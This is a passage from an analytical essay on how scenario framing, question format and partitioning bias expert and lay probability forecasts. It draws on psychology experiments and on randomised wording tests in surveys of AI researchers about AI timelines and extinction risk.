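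On Koehler's account, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true, as a conditional forecast does, should raise their confidence in it, whether or not they are asked to imagine it. Suppose a questionnaire asks what would happen to wages if AI could do every job, and then asks how likely it is that AI will be able to do every job by 2045. The answer to the second question should be higher than if the organisers had asked it first. A sound conditional question could therefore still inflate the unconditional estimates that come after it.

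The account also suggests that the effect should shrink if people stop assuming that the event happens, and it does shrink in experiments where people then explain a different outcome. But the account doesn't explain Sherman and colleagues' result, unless people who fail to picture an event also stop assuming that it happens. The two accounts may well describe different stages of the same process.

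### Life in California

The experiments on the size of an effect had an advantage over those on probability because researchers could compare predictions with reports from people who had lived through the circumstances. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some rated their own life satisfaction from −5 to +5. Others predicted how a student with similar values and interests at one of the other universities would answer.

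The students' ratings of their own lives were almost identical in the two regions, differing by 0.01 points after adjustment for demographics. But students in the Midwest predicted that Californians would be 0.57 points more satisfied than Midwesterners, and students in California predicted a gap of 0.64. Individual answers varied with a standard deviation of about two points, so the predicted gaps were about 0.3 standard deviations. The error was modest compared with the differences between individuals, but it made up nearly all of the predicted gap.

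The students predicted the difference in satisfaction with winter weather fairly accurately. Californians were about 4 points more satisfied with their winters than Midwesterners were, while Midwestern students predicted a gap of 4.4 points and Californian students predicted 3.1. Their mistake was to overestimate how much the weather affected satisfaction with life as a whole. Once Schkade and Kahneman took predicted satisfaction with the climate into account, the remaining gap in predicted overall satisfaction was no longer statistically reliable. An economist could similarly be right that AI will transform customer support but overestimate how much this will add to national output.

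Schkade and Kahneman call this a focusing illusion, but their main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. Californians have a reputation for being happy, and students who believed this would have given the same answers whatever they were attending to. Schkade and Kahneman also tried to manipulate attention by telling half of the students that the survey was about the effect of climate on well-being and the rest that it was about the well-being of students across the country. This made no difference to how important students thought the climate was, and Schkade and Kahneman concluded that the mild prompt didn't make people think of climate when rating their own lives. Mentioning a topic may therefore not be enough to focus attention on it, and a survey's title or opening paragraph about AI may have very little effect.

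In a smaller survey in the same article, Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students how often paraplegics are in good and bad moods. Students who had never known a paraplegic estimated that they were in a good mood 32% of the time and a bad mood 43% of the time. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 53% and 20%. If direct experience corrects the illusion, experts should be less susceptible to it than students, except on subjects nobody has experienced, such as full automation or an AI catastrophe. On those subjects, experts may be in the same position as the students who had never known a paraplegic.

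### The diary exercise

In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) gave the error its current name and manipulated attention directly. Their first study involved 88 students at the University of Virginia and Virginia Tech who cared about college football. One or two months before the two universities' teams met in 1995, the students predicted, on a nine-point scale, how happy they would be after the game and on each of the following days if their team won and if it lost.

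About half of the students, chosen at random, first completed a "diary" that the researchers presented as a separate study. They thought about a particular day shortly after the game, estimated how many hours they would spend on ten activities such as classes, meals and seeing friends, and filled in what they would be doing in each of its 24 hours. The diary didn't mention football. For the three days after the game, these students predicted that the result would affect their happiness less than the other students did. The two groups made similar predictions for the day of the game itself.

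To find out which predictions were more accurate, the researchers asked 263 fans at the two universities about their happiness over five weeks in 1997. On the Mondays and Tuesdays after a game, the fans' happiness was no higher after a win than after a loss. When some fans listed what they had been thinking about that day, only 3 of their 283 answers mentioned the game.

A third study followed 27 students from their predictions to the outcome. The team won, and the table shows the change in the students' happiness ratings from two months earlier to the day after the win.

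| Group | Predicted change after a win | Actual change | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diary | +1.43 | −0.14 | 1.57 |
| Diary | +0.08 | −0.54 | 0.62 |

The diary lowered the predictions by about one standard deviation, which is a very large effect for a questionnaire about meals and classes, but with 27 people the true effect could easily be much smaller. The reduction in the overestimate, which is what matters for accuracy, wasn't statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.10), although a test designed around the pattern the researchers expected gave a significant result.

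Wilson and colleagues then used invented news events. In one study, 73 students imagined that a space shuttle had collided with the Russian station Mir, killing everyone aboard. In another, 62 students imagined that the United States had ended a war with Iraq and a hostage crisis without casualties among the hostages. On average, students in the second study expected to be 2.16 points happier than usual without the diary and 1.08 points happier with it, a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations. The results of these two studies and the first football study were statistically significant, but their p-values were between 0.02 and 0.05. Findings in that range often shrink when other researchers repeat the experiments.

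The researchers checked whether students had guessed what the diary was for and answered accordingly. In one unpublished study and in the study about Iraq, nobody who had filled in the diary picked the right hypothesis from a list. The researchers also tested whether the diary worked by reminding students of pleasures and annoyances that would offset their feelings about the event, or by reminding them that they would be too busy to think about it. A diary with only neutral activities, such as cooking, worked as well as one with pleasant and unpleasant activities, which favours the second explanation. In the study about Iraq, students who had filled in the diary also expected to think less about the war.

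### Disputes over the size of the error

Researchers who study affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own feelings, disagree about how much of the error is real. Experiments usually tell people to imagine an event and then ask how they will feel in general some time later. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and artifact*, argue that participants may think they are being asked how they will feel about the event. A fan who expects to be thrilled whenever a victory comes to mind may be right, but a report of the fan's general happiness two days later measures something else. Levine and colleagues hypothesised that people can accurately predict their feelings about an event, and that the procedure adds to the apparent error in predictions of their general feelings.

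Wilson and colleagues had considered the objection in 2000. In one check, 15 students predicted how often they would be in good and bad moods after a football game, a question that is harder to misread. Their predictions for the frequency of good moods averaged 7.80, but their ratings after their team won averaged 6.47. Wilson and Gilbert objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the meta-analysis by Levine's group had left out contrary studies and miscoded others. Levine's group replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern stayed the same after they made the exclusions and recodings their critics recommended.

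The disagreement matters for AI surveys because respondents could be confused in the same way. An economist who has just read about AI's effect on employment, and is then asked how much employment will change by 2035, may give only the change they expect AI to cause. Demography, trade and the business cycle will also affect employment, so the forecast could be too extreme even if the economist's belief about AI is accurate. Asking separately for the total change and AI's share would help show whether this had happened.

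Some experiments have found no overestimate, or the reverse. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review by an organisation that studies well-being, describes several:

- Americans predicted the intensity of their feelings about the attacks of 11 September 2001 very accurately, at intervals of up to seven years.
- Canadian students of European descent overestimated their future feelings, while Asian students in Canada did not. The researchers attributed this to a more holistic way of thinking.
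- People overestimated how bad they would feel after a breakup, but underestimated how bad they would feel about it on Valentine's Day, when the date itself brought the breakup to mind.
- People were more likely to underestimate their feelings about events that seemed less important and further away.

The last result is in tension with a guess by Wilson and colleagues, who expected focalism to be worse for the distant future because people picture next year as less busy than next week. Most AI scenarios are distant and important, so the two ideas together give no clear prediction about them.

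Evidence from people facing real and serious events is rarer, but the same review includes a study of kidney transplant patients. They predicted that their quality of life a year after the operation would be about 25 points higher on a 100-point scale, but later reported a gain of about 15, so they had overestimated the gain by about two-thirds. They may have overlooked how the rest of their lives would affect their quality of life, or been hopeful, or both.

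Distinction bias, an effect related to focalism, is the tendency to exaggerate how differently two outcomes would feel when comparing them side by side. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021) reports replications of two experiments on this bias that Hsee and Zhang published in 2004, with mixed support overall. In one, the outcomes were copying and pasting 10 or 25 positive or negative words, and people who saw them side by side did not consistently overpredict the difference in happiness. Because distinction bias is a different effect from focalism, these results are little evidence about the diary exercise, but they do show that findings from this period of research can't all be taken at face value.

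### What carries over to AI forecasts

The experiments on probability more closely match questions about whether an AI scenario will happen. They suggest that asking respondents to imagine or explain a scenario would raise their estimates of its probability if they found it easy to picture. They don't give a figure to subtract from a survey's results. Carroll's students were judging a contest between two plausible candidates, and the effect on their estimates is little help in judging whether a 5% estimate of extinction should have been 4% or 0.5%.

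The studies of focalism are harder to apply, because the diary worked by making students expect to think less about the event. A football victory stops affecting people's happiness when they stop thinking about it, but AI's effect on productivity doesn't depend on whether anyone is thinking about AI. Someone forecasting productivity might still neglect other influences on it, but they would need reminders of those influences, such as investment, regulation and the slow pace at which firms reorganise, rather than reminders of everyday life.

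Predictions of when people will finish a task are a closer parallel to forecasts about AI. Students underestimate how long their assignments will take, and Wilson and colleagues suggest that they would predict better if they thought about the other assignments, social events and family visits that will get in the way. AI researchers predicting when a technical milestone will arrive may likewise forget that the people working on it will have other projects and setbacks, which would make their predicted dates too early. But Wilson and colleagues did not test their suggestion in the five studies, which measured only feelings and thoughts.

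Schkade and Kahneman end with the warning that "Nothing that you focus on will make as much difference as you think", but they add in a footnote that the problem is less severe when people focus on things that really are important. Californian weather mattered very little to life satisfaction. If AI turns out to matter a great deal to the economy, focusing on it would produce a smaller error, and focusing on anything else would produce a larger one. Researchers therefore can't use the California error to estimate the size of the AI error without first assuming how important AI will be, which is what the forecasts are meant to estimate.

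Finally, the students in these experiments had usually given the event little thought before the researchers drew their attention to it, whereas many AI researchers have been imagining advanced AI for years. Another minute of imagining may not raise their estimates, so an experiment that varied the wording of a survey could find no effect. But if the laboratory results also apply to long exposure, years of imagining may already have raised their estimates, and comparing answers to the two versions of the survey would not reveal it.

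## Studies of experts given scenarios in other fields

The students in those experiments judged unfamiliar matters with nothing at stake. Researchers have run similar tests on people who make such judgments for a living, and on markets where a biased judgment costs money.

### Professional forecasters and the invasion of Poland

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at an international congress on forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The two events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, but the average estimate was 0.47% for both and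 0.14% for the suspension alone. In another pair of questions, the average was 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

These averages are geometric means, which depend on the ratios between answers, and the forecasters chose from nine categories that began with "less than .01%", 0.1% and 0.5%. If the lowest category counted as 0.01%, moving half of a group from there up to 0.1% would roughly triple the average, so many forecasters may have moved by only one category. Adding the invasion raised the average by a third of a percentage point, which would hardly matter for most forecasts but could matter a great deal for a catastrophe.

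Tversky and Kahneman had given 245 undergraduates similar questions. The students estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance of such a flood caused by an earthquake in California. The added cause multiplied the students' estimate by 1.4 and the forecasters' estimates by 3.4 and 1.6. The questions were different, so this doesn't show that forecasters are worse than students, but it gives no sign that their profession made them less susceptible.

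Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely an effect is if its cause occurs. Relations might well collapse after an invasion of Poland, and people then start from that high conditional probability when judging whether both events will happen. An AI question that names a cause, such as humans losing control of AI, could mislead respondents in the same way. But Tversky and Kahneman think the oil question had a smaller effect because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices. AI researchers asked about extinction probably think of losing control without a reminder, so naming it should affect them less than mentioning the invasion affected the forecasters.

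The detailed question may not have inflated the estimate. Some forecasters may not have thought of Poland until they read the question, and then realised that a crisis there could plausibly end diplomatic relations. If so, it was reasonable for them to raise their estimate, and the plain question produced one that was too low because the group answering it had overlooked Poland. No suspension took place in 1983, but that is compatible with either figure.

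### Mechanics and the car that won't start

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice what a list leaves out. They showed college students a fault tree, a branching chart of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that fails to start. The full chart had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh category for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each category caused. Other students saw a chart with three of the six branches missing and were warned that the remaining categories probably didn't cover everything.

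Anyone who noticed the omission should have moved the missing branches' share into "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports how much of that share was moved by students and by professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience. The table covers the version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches.

| Group | "Other" on the full chart | What "other" should have been on the short chart | What they gave it | Shortfall |
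|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 32.8 points |
| Mechanics | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 22.6 points |

The missing share went to the causes that remained on the chart. Students gave the battery 26% on the full chart and 43% on the short one, while mechanics went from 41% to 48%. Slovic and colleagues conclude that mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. In their data, however, mechanics moved about 41% of the omitted share into "other", compared with 16% for students, which made the mechanics' shortfall about 30% smaller. Only 13 mechanics saw the full chart and 16 the short one, so the true difference could be much larger or close to zero.

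*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later compared experts and laymen on the same kind of task, with similar results. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still did not adjust fully for what was missing.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, distinguish three possible reasons why people give "other" too little probability. The missing causes may not come to mind, respondents may be unsure which problems belong in which category, or they may trust the chart and assume that whatever it omits is rare. All three could affect a survey that listed three routes to an AI catastrophe plus "any other route". Assuming that omitted routes are rare is reasonable if the organisers chose the list with care, though an expert may be more willing than a student to overrule the organisers.

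Fault trees can also make people underestimate the total probability of an event. In a second study with students, those who saw a short chart judged starting failures of any kind less likely than those who saw the full one did. Leaving out causes exaggerated the battery's share but lowered the estimate for starting failures overall. An expert who judges the danger from AI by listing two or three routes to disaster may likewise exaggerate each route and still underestimate the total.

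Slovic and colleagues give an example from nuclear engineering. Designers of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama gave a reactor five emergency cooling systems and treated them as independent. If each of five independent systems failed one time in ten, all five would fail together one time in 100,000. That calculation leaves out events like the fire at Browns Ferry, which damaged the electrical cables of all five systems because they ran close together.

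### Physicians

Doctors make probability judgments daily and usually learn how their patients fared. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford University a case of a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half divided 100% probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest had a longer list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

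Doctors given a short list of two diagnoses and "none of the above" put 50% on "none of the above". Doctors given a longer list, which named three more diagnoses, put a total of 69% on those three and "none of the above". Gastroenteritis got 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one. Since the answers had to add up to 100%, ectopic pregnancy must have got about 19% and 15%. Any doctor knows that abdominal pain can mean appendicitis, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the difference. Requiring answers to add up to 100% didn't solve the problem, because the short list named only two diagnoses and grouped all the others under "none of the above".

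Redelmeier and colleagues then asked 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of only one outcome:

- dying in hospital: 14%
- leaving hospital but dying within a year: 26%
- living for between one and ten years: 55%
- living for more than ten years: 69%

Exactly one of the four outcomes must happen, but the average estimates add up to 164%, with a 95% confidence interval from 134% to 194%. All four estimates also exceeded the frequencies in published studies of such patients. The physicians knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes, which makes it less likely that they took the question as a hint that their outcome was probable.

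This is the closest medical parallel to asking AI experts about one scenario each, and the four averages totalled 164%, which is too far above 100% for some of the theories to explain by themselves. If partition dependence had pulled every answer towards 50% with the same weight w in each group, the averages would total 100% + w × 100%, so w would have to be 0.64. But then no average could be lower than 32%, and the physicians' average for death in hospital was 14%. The random-error model has the same problem because its formula has the same form. Support theory, in which people give the alternatives to a named outcome less support when nobody lists them, has no such limit.

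Dividing the future by date produced the excess without any new medical facts. Surveys that ask one group about AI milestones before 2030 and another about the 2030s could get inflated answers from both. The result also weakens the idea that splitting an AI question by date would distinguish support theory from partition dependence, since Redelmeier and colleagues interpret the excess across date ranges as evidence for support theory.

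The excess disappeared when there were only two outcomes. Among 149 medical students in Toronto who read the same case, some gave the patient a 78% chance of surviving his stay in hospital and others gave him a 21% chance of dying, a total of 99%. Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that people overestimate whatever the question specifies, rather than whatever they are asked to evaluate. "Dying in hospital" and "surviving" are equally specific, so neither probability was inflated relative to the other.

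In the last experiment, 148 medical students decided whether to order a brain scan for a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% ordered the scan. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did. All the students had the same facts about the patient. A list of possibilities can change people's decisions as well as their estimates, though these were students rather than practising doctors.

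### Traders and market prices

Unlike doctors, traders lose their own money when they misjudge a probability. Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996), in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, asked professional options traders to price two kinds of gamble. In the first, the traders knew the odds, and their prices matched the expected value. In the second, the payment depended on future values of various stocks, so the traders had to judge the odds themselves.

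These prices were no longer consistent. A possible event raised the price more when it was the only way to win than when it was added to other ways of winning. For example, a trader might pay $35 for a ticket that wins if a share ends the month in one price range, $35 for a ticket on the next range up, and only $55 for a ticket that covers both. The second range is then worth $35 alone but $20 as an addition. Fox and colleagues attribute the pattern to subadditive judgments of probability.

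Training had therefore taught the traders to use a probability correctly but not to form one. AI experts have no stated odds when they forecast extinction or full automation, so their task resembles the traders' second one.

A market could still get prices right if most of its traders were biased, because a few unbiased traders could profit by betting against the rest. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, looked for partition dependence in four markets. Two were experiments, one a two-hour laboratory market and the other a field market that ran for several weeks on basketball and World Cup football. The other two were existing markets for contracts on economic statistics and bets on horse races. In both experiments, prices depended on how the organisers had divided up the possible outcomes, and data from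 the existing markets fitted the same pattern. Sonnemann and colleagues concede that a special explanation might account for any one of the four results, but argue that no single alternative explains all of them.

According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, the racing data covered 6.3 million starts from 1992 to 2001. Bettors overrated long shots more when fewer horses were running. Partition dependence predicts this because it pulls estimates toward an equal chance for each horse, and that chance is larger in a smaller field.

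Bettors also learn within minutes whether they were right, so the bias persisted despite quick feedback and real money. Racetracks do keep part of every bet, so a well-informed bettor can't profit from correcting an error smaller than that cut. Markets on distant AI scenarios have a similar weakness. A trader who thinks a 5% price for an AI catastrophe by 2050 should be 1% would have to tie up money for decades to earn very little. The market price of such an event is therefore not a reliable check on experts' estimates.

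### Political experts who imagined several futures

None of these studies shows whether experts would judge better if they considered many possibilities in detail. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades, tested this in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He divided experts by thinking style into "hedgehogs", who explained most events through one big idea, and "foxes", who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily. Foxes generally forecast better.

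In exercises on the futures of Canada and Japan, Tetlock asked participants for the probabilities of broad outcomes, such as the status quo continuing or the country changing for better or worse. He then had them work through more detailed scenarios under each outcome, including, for Canada, ways Quebec might secede. If the broad outcomes were exhaustive, the probabilities of the scenarios under them should still have added up to 100%.

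Foxes changed their estimates most. They found something plausible in scenario after scenario and raised the probability of each, until their totals went well over 100%. Hedgehogs were more inclined to dismiss scenarios that didn't fit their main idea, so their estimates changed less. The exercise made the foxes' forecasts less accurate and removed much of their usual advantage, because they had shifted probability from the status quo to dramatic changes that mostly didn't happen.

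This evidence is unusually relevant because it concerns accuracy as well as coherence. But the evidence on accuracy comes from only two countries, and Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty failed by only about one percentage point. Had the vote gone the other way, those who raised their estimate of secession might have looked perceptive. The rise in the totals past 100% doesn't depend on that vote.

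Tetlock's result suggests that recruiting open-minded experts may not cure focalism. Taking unfamiliar possibilities seriously usually improved the forecasts of these experts, whom he calls foxes, but it also made them easier to persuade with a good story. An AI panel might respond in the same way if it reads several vivid scenarios of rapid progress and none of ordinary progress. Superforecasters think much like foxes, though they also tend to give more consistent probabilities than other people.

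### The dispute over scenario planning

Since the 1970s, companies and governments have used scenarios to test strategies rather than to estimate probabilities. Planners write several stories about the future and ask whether a strategy would survive each of them. Paul Schoemaker defended the practice in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) while accepting the psychologists' findings. He argued that managers are usually overconfident and consider too narrow a range of futures. Detailed stories make neglected futures seem more likely than they are, so the conjunction fallacy can offset the overconfidence. In Schoemaker's experiments, working with several scenarios led people to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities.

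Experts can give ranges that are too narrow. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the seven ranges did. If the ranges had been well judged and the errors independent, all seven would miss in only about 1 in 128 such tests. The engineers judged the same embankment with similar methods, so their errors were probably related, but the result still suggests overconfidence.

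Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek compared one scenario with several in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996). Reading scenarios tended to make people more confident in their forecasts. People who read conflicting scenarios also gave wider ranges, but people who read a single scenario did not. Someone can thus see more outcomes as possible and still feel surer of their own judgment. An AI survey would need to ask for both a range and a confidence rating to detect both changes.

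Granger Morgan and David Keith took the opposite view from Schoemaker in *Improving the Way We Think About Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide* (2008). Past energy projections had been systematically overconfident, and analysts had tried to express their uncertainty through a few detailed storylines, usually without probabilities. Morgan and Keith argue that such storylines make overconfidence worse, because each added detail makes a storyline seem more probable and other routes to the same result harder to think of. Someone who reads a detailed account of a coal revival causing high emissions may forget that population growth or cheap gas could lead to equally high emissions.

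Their argument relies mainly on laboratory findings about judgment, not on an experiment in which energy analysts worked with and without storylines. Schoemaker's evidence is more direct, but wider ranges aren't necessarily better. A forecaster's 90% range for AI's contribution to growth might widen from 0–1 points to 0–4 points after reading two scenarios. That is an improvement if the old range was too narrow, but the forecaster could still give each scenario far too high a probability.

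The two sides are therefore less opposed than they seem. Schoemaker wants planners to notice more possibilities, while Morgan and Keith worry about what readers will think is likely. Tversky and Kahneman recognized both concerns in 1983, writing that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but can be highly misleading as the main tool for assessing probability.

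### How much expertise helps

Only the fault-tree study gave experts and novices the same task and published figures that allow a direct comparison. Its estimate that the bias was about 30% smaller among mechanics is too imprecise to apply to other fields. The physicians' total of 164% and the forecasters' answers about Poland show that experts can make large errors, but there is no novice group to compare them with.

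The type of knowledge seems to matter more than professional status. Mechanics have seen many cars fail to start for reasons that weren't on the chart, which probably helped them notice some of the omissions. AI researchers have similar experience of projects that missed deadlines and models that disappointed users, so their expertise should reduce the effect more for questions about the next model or the next few years of adoption than for questions about extinction.

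None of these studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Doctors learn what happened to their patients, and bettors find out who won, but neither usually learns how the question's wording affected their judgment. Learning the outcome can improve a forecaster's knowledge without correcting this bias.

The effect of the number of scenarios depends on the rules for answering. If four physicians each judge one outcome, all their estimates can be too high without anyone noticing, whereas one physician judging all four would at least see the total. Tetlock's foxes considered many scenarios and still gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The Stanford doctors' probabilities had to total exactly 100%, but they still favoured the diagnoses that were listed separately. The evidence favours asking for a complete set of outcomes at a similar level of detail, with ordinary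 futures described as fully as striking ones.

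## Randomised wording experiments in surveys about AI

AI researchers may react to a question differently from mechanics and physicians, so the most relevant experiments are those on AI researchers. AI Impacts runs several in ESPAI by randomly giving respondents different versions of some questions. The 2023 round had answers from 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. In 2025, AI Impacts still described the results of the 2024 round as "coming soon".

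### How ESPAI assigns question versions

At each stage of the questionnaire, software randomly picks which question, or which version of a question, the respondent sees next. AI Impacts sent most questions to between 5% and 50% of respondents, so a survey of 2,778 people can have only 655 answers to one question. The random choices at different stages are independent, except that each respondent sees all timing questions in the same one of two formats.

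Random assignment makes the groups comparable even though only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, all the estimates might be too high, but a difference between two versions would still come from the questions. Selective dropout could bias the comparison, but 95% of respondents reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

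Some respondents clearly struggled with the format. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues report discarding answers from 206 people who rated a milestone less likely to arrive by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. The discarded answers made up about 3% of those on timing, too few to explain the larger gaps between question wordings.

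### A probability for a year, or a year for a probability

Half of the respondents estimated the probability that AI would be able to do something within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average forecast for HLMI reached 50% after 34 years among those who gave probabilities and 17 years among those who gave numbers of years.

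The raw answers contain the same gap, so the curve fitting didn't create it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the median respondent who gave dates expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 20 years, while the median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance at only 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. The effect also appears for single jobs. The median respondent asked about 2043 gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do a retail salesperson's job by then, but about 85% of those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50% named 2043 or earlier.

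Scenario-focused questions usually ask for the probability of an outcome by a given year. In ESPAI, this format produced the later forecasts, which is evidence that asking for the probability of a described AI scenario doesn't always inflate it. However, both groups read the same description of HLMI, and neither got a reminder of obstacles or a list of alternative futures, so both forecasts could be too early.

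Partition dependence and random error don't explain the gap, since both push probabilities towards 50%. The medians of respondents who gave dates were 10% after 5 years and 50% after 20, which implies a probability between 10% and 50% after 10 years. A push towards 50% should have made the 10-year answers of respondents who gave probabilities even higher than that, but their median was 10%.

Koehler's idea that people temporarily assume a hypothesis is true fits better. Anyone asked when the chance of HLMI will reach 90% has to suppose that it will. Respondents could type "never", which Grace and colleagues converted to 100 million years, but asking for a number of years does little to encourage that answer. Respondents who give probabilities can express the same doubt by typing 0%.

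AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reported the effect earlier, among AI experts in the 2016 survey and, during the survey's preparation, among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. AI Impacts calls the evidence modest and doesn't know which format is more reliable. It is becoming possible to test their accuracy, since AI systems have now reached some of the milestones that respondents forecast in both formats.

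A survey on a different subject didn't find the effect. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel. Some respondents gave probabilities for 2024, 2034 and 2100, and others gave the years when they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two formats (p = 0.88).

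The researchers' raw medians for 2100 do differ in the same direction as in ESPAI. Those who gave probabilities put the chance by 2100 at 70%, while those who gave dates expected it to reach 90% that year. Dreksler and colleagues warn that respondents who gave dates couldn't choose "never", which may have made their forecasts too early. Still, the format halved the time to HLMI in one survey of AI researchers but made little overall difference in another, so it would be wrong to apply a standard correction for it.

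The same survey can be used to check whether separate estimates add up to more than 100%. Researchers who gave probabilities put the chance of AI with subjective experience by 2100 at 61% on average, and researchers in general put the chance that it would never exist at 29%. These add up to 90%, leaving a plausible 10% for the time after 2100. The public's estimates added up to 95%. Asking separately about parts of the future therefore didn't produce an excess like the physicians' 164%. But "by 2100" and "never" are almost opposites, and support theory predicts that estimates for opposites will add up to 100%.

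### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts also randomly chose whether to ask respondents about HLMI, which concerns all tasks, or about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, the average forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for the 1,714 answers about tasks and in 2116 for the 774 answers about occupations. The gap was larger in 2022, when the dates were 2060 and 2164.

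Adamczewski reports that respondents asked about all tasks gave a median chance of 30% within 20 years, while those asked about all occupations gave 2%. For the 10-year horizon, the medians were 10% and 0%, respectively.

Respondents in the occupations group first estimated when four jobs would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated when that would happen. Many named jobs in computing and mathematics, the sciences or healthcare. After these questions, they estimated when all occupations would be automated.

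This sequence reminds respondents of the difficult cases. All occupations can be automated only once the last one can, so someone who expects that surgeons can't be automated until 2090 can't coherently answer 2050 for all occupations. The same logic applies to "every task", but respondents asked about that see no list to remind them of it and may think of ordinary office work. Tversky and Kahneman found that people overestimate the chance that every step in a chain succeeds, and thinking about the hardest step might correct this. If it did so here, thinking about concrete obstacles made the forecast decades later, and the answers to the question about tasks were too early.

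However, the two groups' questions differed in more than the assumption of undisrupted science, which only the question about tasks included. The longest period was 40 years for tasks and 50 for occupations, a mistake that AI Impacts kept for consistency with earlier rounds. In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues add that, judging by their test interviews, people may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations. Others may have thought that automating an occupation requires firms to adopt the technology, despite being told to consider only feasibility. A much cleaner experiment would give everyone the question about all occupations and randomly place the questions about particular jobs before or after it.

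A third method, which didn't ask about a future scenario, gave a date close to the one for tasks. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had advanced towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Grace and colleagues extended that rate in a straight line, and the median area reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. This is some evidence that the question about tasks didn't inflate the forecast. But one research area reaching human level is a much smaller achievement than machines doing every task, so the 19-year estimate is compatible with a much later date for all tasks.

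Readers mostly see the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 of the articles that cite the preprint and found that seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the date for occupations. Adamczewski recommends combining the two sets of answers with equal weight, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. That would prevent selective quotation, but it would mix answers to two questions that people may have understood differently.

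### Three questions about extinction

Near the end of the 2023 survey, each respondent saw one of three questions about AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment. The table gives the results listed in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) and in the paper, with the five-outcome question for comparison.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
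| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact of HLMI, one of five outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Although the question about control is narrower than the general one, its mean answer was 3.2 percentage points higher. A Welch test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 5.5 points for this difference (p ≈ 0.007). The test uses the standard deviations in the preprint. In 2022 the difference was 4.8 points, but with only about 150 people in each group, the interval runs from −0.6 to 10.2.

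Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the mean for the question about control was only about 1.2 times the mean for the general question, and the difference in the share who gave at least 10% isn't statistically significant by itself.

The conjunction fallacy would produce this pattern. The effect should be small among AI researchers, who probably think of losing control of AI without a reminder.

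Several innocent readings could produce the same result:

- Some respondents may have taken "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as something to assume, and estimated how likely it would be to end in catastrophe. That conditional probability can reasonably be higher than the probability of the whole sequence.
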